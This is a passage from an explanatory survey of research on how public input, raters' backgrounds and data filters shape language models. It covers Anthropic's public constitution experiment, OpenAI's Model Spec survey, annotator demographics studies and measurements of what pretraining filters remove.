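Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. One was that the AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, and another was that it should protect free speech even when the content might be offensive. Participants had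 to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers moderated the statements down to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. They then chose among the rest using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software grouped the participants by how they voted, which produced two opinion groups. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group.

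Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants. If 95% of this group and 40% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 84% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included. The measure protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also excludes principles the groups disagree on. Mouffe might object that the resulting document looks like a consensus because the method removed the conflict.

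Still, there was little conflict to remove. For the median statement, the shares of participants who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart.

The researchers took the 95 highest-scoring ideas from the public because Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. They matched the number so that the two documents would have similar content density and the existing training method would be more likely to work. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded each one as an instruction of the kind the model uses during training to judge its own possible answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

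About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Anthropic's version drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so it did not reflect only the opinions of Anthropic's employees.

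### Effects on the trained model

Everything else about the two models was the same, including the original training text, human ratings, number of training steps and random seeds, so any consistent difference between them should come from the constitutions. However, the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not measure how much the results would vary with other seeds.

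The two models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad knowledge exam and 85.6% on school maths problems, and the standard model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. Human raters who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The standard model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

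The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured it with BBQ, a test made up of questions about people that don't include enough information to answer them. For example, a model might be told about a young and an old job applicant and asked which one is bad with computers. A model that picks the old applicant is relying on a stereotype. The public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories, including age, race and religion, with a comparatively large drop for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's principle about disability may explain that drop.

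Changing the constitution made no measurable difference to the models' political leaning, however. When the researchers gave both models questions from US opinion surveys, both answered more like liberals than conservatives. Compared with the other model's answers, the public model's were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, following the public's wish for impartiality. A model can therefore follow a population's principles while resembling its opinions less.

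On questions with a factual answer, the public model gave more information. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. When asked about legalising murder, the public model tended to argue against the idea, while the standard model tended to decline to discuss it. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so these examples show the kinds of difference but not how often users would encounter them.

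The experiment is good evidence that changing a model's written principles changes its behaviour, but weaker evidence that the writers' backgrounds matter. The two constitutions had different writers, but their contents were also selected and phrased differently. The lower bias scores might come from the public's values, or from a method that favoured uncontroversial statements and removed repeated ideas. Anthropic's constitution used the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers merged such repetitions in the public constitution. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could put its own staff through the same voting and editing, train a third model on the result and compare it with the model trained on the public constitution.

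The public's control was also limited. Participants wrote and voted on the statements, but the researchers chose the population, the opening examples, the moderation rules, the cut-off and the final wording. Huang and colleagues list these decisions and warn that each could make the constitution a less accurate record of what the public wanted. They had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

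### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked members of the public to judge answers rather than write rules. In February 2025, it mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own languages. The company wanted to compare their preferences with its written principles, the Model Spec.

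Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking. OpenAI selected the requests and generated the answers, three of the four to represent different opinions. A separate AI model, the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec.

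The people and the ranker agreed about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would agree with the people half the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is only an approximate measure of public support for the Model Spec. Much of the document is open to interpretation, and the ranker had to interpret it in each case. The ranker was also trained on human preference data, so some of its agreement with the participants could come from that training rather than from the text it was supposed to apply. OpenAI acknowledges both problems.

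OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher's method found that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But the researcher's method would be slow with many more participants.

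OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some and postponing or rejecting others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. Reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as mass manipulation through political messages aimed at individuals. OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept changes to the document's highest-ranking rules, especially those that apply across its whole platform.

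OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It also did not report training models on the old and new versions and comparing them, as Anthropic had done, so the study documents changes to the text but does not measure their effect on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind. Neither company seems to have published another controlled comparison between a model trained on the public's principles and one trained on the company's own.

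## Studies of raters and the models trained on their judgements

Huang and colleagues kept the human ratings the same while changing a model's written principles. People outside a company can also influence a model through ratings. Some researchers have checked whether people from different backgrounds judge the same text differently. A few have then trained models on different groups' judgements and compared the results.

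### Who finds a post offensive

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including whether hate speech does harm and whether racial inequality exists.

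Beliefs predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts better than race or gender did. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as less racist (r = −0.57), and their scores accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings (r² ≈ 0.33). The gap between Black and white participants was small by comparison, with average offensiveness ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 on a five-point scale.

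The posts in African American English are closer to the alarm-clock joke. Sap and colleagues found no significant difference in how offensive white and Black participants found these posts, though they had expected white participants to find them more offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives found the posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberals did, although some of these posts also contained swear words or slurs. Recruiting more Black raters to protect the joke might therefore have less effect than a developer would expect.

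Pei and Jurgens tested a wider range of tasks in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023). Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 judgements by 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race. Some rated Reddit comments for offensiveness, and others rated emails for politeness, rewrote emails or answered reading questions. After adjustment for gender, age and education, Black participants rated the comments about 0.29 points more offensive on a five-point scale than white participants did. People in their early sixties gave offensiveness ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's ratings hardly differed, whereas in Sap and colleagues' first study women found the anti-Black posts more offensive than men did.

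Both studies used American raters, but Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through a website where people take part in experiments to learn how they compare with others. The volunteers gave 16,299 judgements on 600 short texts, half about whether an action is socially acceptable and half about possible hate speech. The researchers averaged each group's judgements and correlated them with the labels in existing datasets and with the outputs of models. Labels in Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday moral judgements, correlated at 0.76 with the judgements of people from English-speaking countries and at 0.45 with those of people from Latin America. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the figures were 0.74 and 0.47.

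The difference in group size probably explains part of this gap. English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 judgements on social acceptability, about 28 for each text, while Latin America supplied 281, fewer than one per text. An average of 28 people's ratings is much steadier than one person's rating, so it will correlate more strongly with almost anything related to it. Santy and colleagues suggest that researchers' own positionality leads to such patterns, but they measured agreement with finished datasets and models. The same pattern could arise if the makers had used whichever raters were easiest to recruit.

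### How much demographics explain

Two groups can have different averages even though most of the disagreement lies within each group. Researchers can also easily mistake a few individuals' habits for a group's opinion. The 13,036 offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN came from only 262 people, who each rated about 50 comments. Some people rate everything harshly, and if a few of them happen to be in their sixties, their many harsh ratings will look like strong evidence about that age group. Pei and Jurgens's statistical model accounted for differences in offensiveness between comments but not for differences in harshness between raters.

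The earlier formula for averaging correlated predictions also applies here, because another rating by the same person adds less information than one by somebody new. If ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2 after accounting for the comments rated (an illustrative figure), the 13,036 ratings provide only as much information for comparing groups as about 1,200 independent ones. The margins of error would then be 3.3 times as wide, and the gap of 0.31 points for people in their early sixties would no longer be statistically significant.

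Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of harmful language, including POPQUORN, allowing for differences between raters as well as between texts. In POPQUORN and a second dataset, on hate speech, no demographic trait had a clear overall effect, but some combinations did. Older raters in POPQUORN reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones. In the hate-speech data, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. Comparing age groups alone would not show this, because the two effects cancel out.

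Maurer and colleagues used a cautious method that shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so modest overall differences may still exist. Even the effects that remained did not always hold in a different group of people. When the researchers randomly split the 4,309 raters in a third dataset into two halves with similar demographics, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

Demographics are also a poor guide to how an individual will rate a text. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict particular people's ratings, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education improved the predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but adding an identification number improved them much more. For people with no ratings in the training data, the improvement from demographics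 was negligible. Where demographics did help, it was mainly for raters with an unusual combination of traits, which worked like an identification number.

The text itself often affects labels more than any of these factors. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in labels of sexism to differences between tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and unexplained variation combined. That share depends on the material, since raters have much more room to differ on a set of borderline posts than on a mixture of obvious insults and harmless remarks.

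### The answers raters can choose from

When developers collect preference data for a chatbot, raters usually choose between answers that a model has written. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied how this limits what the ratings can show. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants picked one of four answers. Some answers leaned towards tradition or security, and others towards secular values or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country.

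The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' answers leaned almost uniformly towards secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of the people's preferences.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One rater wants a reply that draws on religious faith, and another wants a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, both raters must pick one of them, and the data will not show that their preferences differ. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers representing "diverse values" raised the share to 60%.

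The choice of candidate answers also affected training. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards each of four kinds of values. With the usual candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as chance would predict. With more varied candidates, they won around 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because an AI judge picked the preferred answers, the experiment shows how the candidates affect training but doesn't show what any group of people wants. Still, a developer who recruits raters from five countries and offers them four similar answers will learn little about how the raters differ.

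Zhang and colleagues used the more varied method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same request. HH, an older preference dataset, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, with only one rater for each request.

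### Training models on separate groups' ratings

There are hints from existing products that models inherit their raters' differences. Sap and colleagues compared people's ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The gap narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers called this part of the study a pilot. The comparison also cannot establish that the detector's raters caused the pattern.

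Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested the cause directly by training models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (recognising and considering the user's feelings), giving 27,375 ratings in total. Some of the prompts were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". An uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes with an instruction to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

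Ali and colleagues found that the odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women, though they describe this as men rating the answers 18% less toxic. If half of the women rated an answer above some point on the scale, about 45% of the men would. On emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 44% higher for Black participants than for white ones, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals.

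The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each of the fine-tuned models' answers a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present (1) or absent (0).

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
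| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

In the second row, the scorer judged about five more answers in every hundred to be emotionally aware. All three differences were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the seven models. These results are more direct evidence that background has an effect than the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, who found no sign that an engineer's gender or ethnicity affected how biased their program was.

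The seven models agree, so the result does not depend on one model. But they all learned from the same people, and another sample of men and women might give a different result. The 138 Black participants rated five answers each, so the comparison by race used at most 690 of their ratings. A useful check would be to split the women's ratings at random, train a model on each half and compare the two models. Ali and colleagues report no such comparison.

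Their other results suggest that the choice of ratings can have side effects. One of the models, Qwen3-14B, scored from 51.4% to 61.4% on a general-knowledge exam depending on which ratings it was trained on, although none of the ratings concerned general knowledge.

### Ways of merging disagreement

About three people rated each answer, and in 85% of cases they did not all choose the same point on the scale. Before training, a developer has to decide how to handle these disagreements. Ali and colleagues compared five methods, using the toxicity ratings of all participants. The table shows the number of labels left before the researchers formed training pairs, and the last figure is an estimate from the rate of disagreement.

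| Method | Labels left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

In this experiment, the choice of how to handle disagreement among raters had a larger effect than the raters' gender. The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings. The gap between keeping every rating and requiring full consensus is 0.203, almost six times the gap for gender. A five-point rating scale lowered toxicity by 0.044 more than a yes-or-no scale, a difference about as large as the one for gender.

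The result for full consensus needs care because that method discards most of the data, and a model trained on so few examples may change little whatever the raters think. Comparing averaging with majority vote is fairer because both leave one label per answer, and averaging still did better by 0.071. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 5, 3 and 3, the majority vote is 3, and the person who was certain the answer was toxic has no influence. The average is 3.67, which rounds to 4.

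The training method treats divided opinions differently from unanimous ones. Ali and colleagues mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. Take a pair in which *A* is the better answer and *B* the worse one. Let *d* measure how far training has shifted the model towards *A*, as the change in the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of *A* and *B*. DPO adjusts the model to reduce

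−log σ(*d*), where σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

If three out of five raters prefer *A* and the developer keeps all five judgements, the average loss is −0.6 log σ(*d*) − 0.4 log σ(−*d*). This is lowest when σ(*d*) = 0.6, or *d* ≈ 0.41, so training raises the ratio of *A* to *B* by a factor of 1.5, beyond which the loss would increase. If the developer takes a majority vote first, only the preference for *A* remains, and training keeps pushing the model towards *A* for as long as it runs.

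On divisive answers, a majority vote should therefore move a model further than the full set of ratings would, so it is surprising that the full set lowered toxicity more. This may be partly because the full set contains more examples, and partly because it preserves how strongly raters felt, as averaging also does.

A model trained on every rating may still not represent every view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size. In one group, 80% of people prefer an option, and in the other, 20% do. A model that reverses these figures is badly wrong about both groups but still correctly predicts that half of the whole population prefers the option. Ali and colleagues measured whether toxicity fell, so their experiment does not show whether the models could express the raters' different views.

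### Generous raters and lower scores

Black and conservative participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware than white and liberal participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues attribute the results to deep differences in how groups evaluate emotional quality, but this does not explain why those models scored lower rather than higher.

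One possible explanation is that generous raters give a model less to learn from. Suppose one person rates a warm answer 5 and a perfunctory answer 4, while another rates them 4 and 2. The first person's average is higher, but the second separates the answers more clearly. DPO learns from the contrast between answers, not their average rating, so it has no preference to learn when a rater gives both answers 5. And if a developer treats every answer rated 4 or above as good, the model learns to imitate the first rater's perfunctory answer. The results for gender fit this explanation, because men rated the answers as less toxic and the models trained on their ratings were more toxic.

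The scorer may also have favoured one group's idea of emotional awareness. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models judge politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and compared their judgements with those of different groups of people. When not told whose perspective to take, the models generally matched white and college-educated raters best. The study did not cover GPT-4o-mini, emotional awareness or political views. But if GPT-4o-mini has a similar leaning, it could give higher marks to models trained on white participants' ratings even when Black readers preferred the other models' answers.

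Ali and colleagues checked the scorer by having two experts judge 50 answers independently, and the experts agreed with it 85% of the time on average. This makes gross errors unlikely, but the check is too coarse to settle the puzzle because the 15% disagreement rate is about three times the size of the differences between the models. Random errors would tend to cancel out in a comparison of two models, but errors that favour one style of answer would not. The two experts could also share the scorer's biases.

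Country may also have affected the results. The researchers adjusted for country when they analysed the participants' ratings, but they balanced the training sets only by the number of ratings. If the Black participants were more often American than the white participants, comparing the models trained on their ratings would mix the effects of race with those of nationality and language.

A better test would have Black and white readers, and liberals and conservatives, score the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If each group found the models trained on its own ratings more emotionally aware, GPT-4o-mini's scoring would be the likely cause of the puzzle. If all the groups agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores, the explanation about generous ratings would be more plausible.

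### Mistakes and points of view

Some disagreement between raters comes from error. Orlikowski and colleagues list mistakes, deliberately bad answers and individual preferences among its causes. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they had recruited, for reasons such as failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving everything the same rating. Keeping those people's ratings for the sake of diversity would have trained the models on careless answers.

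A chance pattern in the data can also be mistaken for a group's point of view. In the hate-speech data, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters seemed to judge posts with slang and misspellings as less hateful. They concluded that more Hindu raters had happened to receive posts of this kind that they considered harmless. A model trained on these ratings might learn this connection, even though it is unrelated to Hindus' views or to what makes a post hateful.

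Researchers who want to keep disagreement can reply that if raters differed only because of random, careless mistakes, knowing who had rated a text would not help to predict the rating. In the experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, it helped considerably, even on texts that were not in the training data. This shows that raters have stable habits, although some may be as trivial as avoiding the ends of the scale.

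A minority rating may be correct, and so may a rating that conflicts with the official label. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 reading questions on which their participants' answers did not fully match the official ones. In eight cases, the participants were right and the official answer was wrong.

After separating careless ratings from sincere ones, a developer must still decide which sincere ratings to use. In Sap and colleagues' study, the people with high scores for racist beliefs had passed attention checks, and their lower ratings of anti-Black posts reflected those beliefs. A developer who keeps every rating will include theirs, but a majority vote may overrule the people a post attacks.

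Maurer and colleagues suggest matching raters to the material, for example by asking many women from different backgrounds to judge slurs against women. Sap and colleagues propose two options for African American English: including raters who speak the dialect, or telling raters beforehand that its features are not toxic in themselves. A developer could test the effect of that instruction by having the same raters judge posts like the alarm-clock joke with and without it.

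## Measurements of what data filters remove

A model learns from an enormous body of text before raters judge its answers, and filters determine what that text contains. Filters process so many pages that nobody reads most of what they delete, but researchers can measure a filter's effect by running it on a sample of pages and counting what it removes.

### How the main filters work

The simplest filter is a word blocklist. C4, a collection of English web text on which Google trained its T5 model, excludes every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The alarm-clock joke contains no such word, but the filter would delete it if one appeared further down the same page. Developers also block whole websites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a collection whose makers identified adult pages with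 a list of about 3.7 million web addresses.

The word list was written to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene completions, and schools use the address list to control internet access. A developer who reuses such a list to filter training data inherits the judgements of people who had a different task in mind.

A toxicity classifier gives each text a score, and the developer removes texts that score above a chosen cut-off. Perspective API scores texts from 0 to 1, and its documentation suggests cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.9. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues applied it to a version of C4 without the blocklist. A cut-off of 0.9 left 95% of the data, and a cut-off of 0.3 left 61%.

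For a quality classifier, developers pick some text they consider good and train a program to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI's good examples were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A program of this kind gives each word or phrase *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, which is positive if the phrase is more typical of the good examples. If *x*ᵢ measures how often the phrase occurs on a page and *b* is a constant, the page's score is

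P(high quality) = σ(*b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

where σ is the same function as in the DPO formula and turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The score measures resemblance to the chosen examples, so a false page in the right style can do well.

Newer "educational" classifiers use grades instead of examples. A large language model grades a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A smaller program that needs less computing power then learns to predict these grades and scores the remaining pages.

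### The C4 blocklist

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%. They then labelled each page with a program that uses patterns from tweets and US census data to estimate which variety of English a text is in. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English.

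In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. When the researchers read a small sample of deleted pages containing the words "lesbian" and "gay", they judged 22% and 36% of them harmless, respectively, so C4's makers would have wanted most of the deletions in that sample.

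The 42% figure depends on the labelling program, which is often wrong. Deas and colleagues used the same program and had three native speakers of African American English check its labels on pages from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the program was least confident, but in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or of artists such as the rapper Lil Wayne, so the 42% may partly reflect the removal of pages about hip hop. But all 17 grammatical features of the dialect that Deas and colleagues searched for, including the habitual "be", were rarer after blocklisting. The blocklist therefore seems to remove the dialect disproportionately, though by how much is uncertain.

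### What quality classifiers reward

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

Each of these factors had a small effect. Doubling local home values went with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score, as did 17 more graduates per 100 adults. But the effects add up. Take two public schools of the same size, one in an entirely urban county where 60% of nearby adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, the other in an entirely rural county where the figures are 15% and $100,000. The researchers' model predicts a gap of

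0.069 × 1 + 0.059 × 0.45 + 0.010 × 3 ≈ 0.126

or almost 13 percentage points. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and the researchers knew about the students' neighbourhoods but not their families. An article's subject could matter more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter was no guide to accuracy, as news from unreliable outlets scored about as high as news from reliable ones.

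*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on a much larger scale, using 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. The researchers simulated keeping only the highest-scoring 10% of pages. If scores were unrelated to subject, each filter would keep 10% of the pages on each subject. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter kept 27% of pages from news and media sites. A classifier that used only Wikipedia as its example of good text kept 26% of pages from research and university sites, more than for any other subject.

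The filters generally kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but a country's economic output was not significantly related to its pages' scores. Filters that select English text had a clearer geographical effect. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe. Pages from regions with low scores often contained some text in other languages. Many of the East Asian sites were about products and equipment, but Asian pages still scored lowest on all four English filters after the researchers adjusted for subject.

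Educational classifiers also reward style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which selected much of Apertus's early English text, rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) went from rejected to accepted. Some of the rewritten pages may have been better for learning, because clear organisation helps readers. However, when students graded 100 pages using the same instructions as the language model that had trained the classifier, their grades were 0.77 points lower on average. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages could be smaller.

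Developers of image generators filter pictures too. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied DataComp, a collection of captioned images. Its makers used an OpenAI model called CLIP to keep the 30% of images that best matched their captions. Among pictures with one detectable face, software labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the share labelled female fell from about 41% to 38%. The filter was also more likely to remove images whose captions included words such as "lesbian" or "transgender". But it kept faces labelled Black more often than faces labelled white, so it did not always favour the largest group. The gender and race labels are a program's guesses, and some of the differences may come from how carefully websites write their captions.

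### Seven filters on the same pages

These studies used different pages, which makes their filters hard to compare. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on the same five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each sample had about 103,000 English pages. They used software to find people's names on these pages and look them up in a database of 10.8 million people, drawn mainly from Wikidata, a public store of structured facts. They then grouped the people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin, counting minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as post-colonial.

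An average sample mentioned people 128,025 times, including 85,276 mentions of Western men, 15,272 of post-colonial men, 22,185 of Western women and 5,292 of post-colonial women. Women made up 21.5% of mentions before filtering. The table shows how much each filter removed. The last column is calculated from the other figures and assumes that the researchers' removal rates for sentences also apply to mentions.

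| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
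| Wikipedia quality filter | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Web-text quality filter | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The word blocklist leaves 98,342 mentions of men and 26,386 of women, so 21.2% of these mentions are of women. The web-text filter, which used pages popular on Reddit as its examples of good text, leaves 56,009 mentions of men and 18,366 of women, which raises the women's share to 24.7%.

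Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. The blocklist removes mentions of women at almost twice the rate for men, but this lowers women's share of mentions by only 0.3 percentage points. The web-text filter raises it by 3.2 points. The researchers discount the quality filters because these remove harmful text poorly. That makes sense when measuring the side effects of harm reduction, but a model learns from the text that is left, whatever the filter's purpose. If a developer used the blocklist and the web-text filter together, women's share would probably rise.

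Origin made even less difference. Post-colonial people accounted for 16.1% of mentions before filtering and between 15.9% and 16.5% afterwards, depending on the filter.

Overall shares can hide larger changes for particular groups. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Some of the gender gap therefore comes from removing pornography, which many developers want to do. Other deletions look like mistakes, since the blocklist's most frequent match was "dick", which is also a man's name, and the hate-speech list's five most frequent matches included "married to".

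The choice of classifier also affects which harms a developer removes. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

The study counts the people a page mentions, not its author, and only if they are notable enough to appear in the database. It would therefore miss the removal of a forum post that mentions none of them, such as a user's joke about an alarm clock.

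### Developers' reasons and disclosures

Developers have good reasons to filter. Much of the web is repeated legal notices, stray computer code, spam and pornography. C4's makers wanted to remove offensive language, and Google's report on its Gemma models states the aim of reducing "the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances". Filtering out poor text can also improve a model's test scores. Developers can also detect toxic text without removing it, as Stranisci and Hardmeier note Meta did for Llama 3, and use the information later in development.

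To find out what developers disclose, Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, mostly for models that ranked well on public leaderboards. They identified eight strategies:

- using only established sources, such as Wikipedia
- collecting pages by a rule, such as links with enough Reddit votes
- quality classifiers
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and similar rules
- blocklists of web addresses
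- human involvement in choosing or checking data
- a company's own safety policy

For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a strategy.

The survey also describes a decline in openness. The makers of early models such as BERT chose established sources and did not filter for harm. After researchers criticised large web datasets around 2021, some developers published their filters and data. More recent reports tend to be vague. In its report on Gemini, for instance, Google says it removes harmful content "based on our policies". There are exceptions, and the survey does not cover Apertus or Olmo 3, whose makers released their data. It also predates the European Union's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

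Longpre and colleagues found that developers who name their filters rarely explain why they chose them. Without an explanation, outsiders can measure a filter's effect but cannot tell whether the developers chose it out of conviction, for convenience or on an employer's instructions.

### Models trained on differently filtered text

Removing text about a group does not necessarily change what a model says. To test whether filtering affects a model's behaviour, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 small models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. They varied one decision about the data at a time, so any consistent difference between the models results from that decision. The table gives results for the models trained on C4, including the average change in their scores on question-answering tests.

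| Filter | Data left | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Mild quality filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Strict quality filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Mild toxicity filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Strict toxicity filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Removal of the least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |

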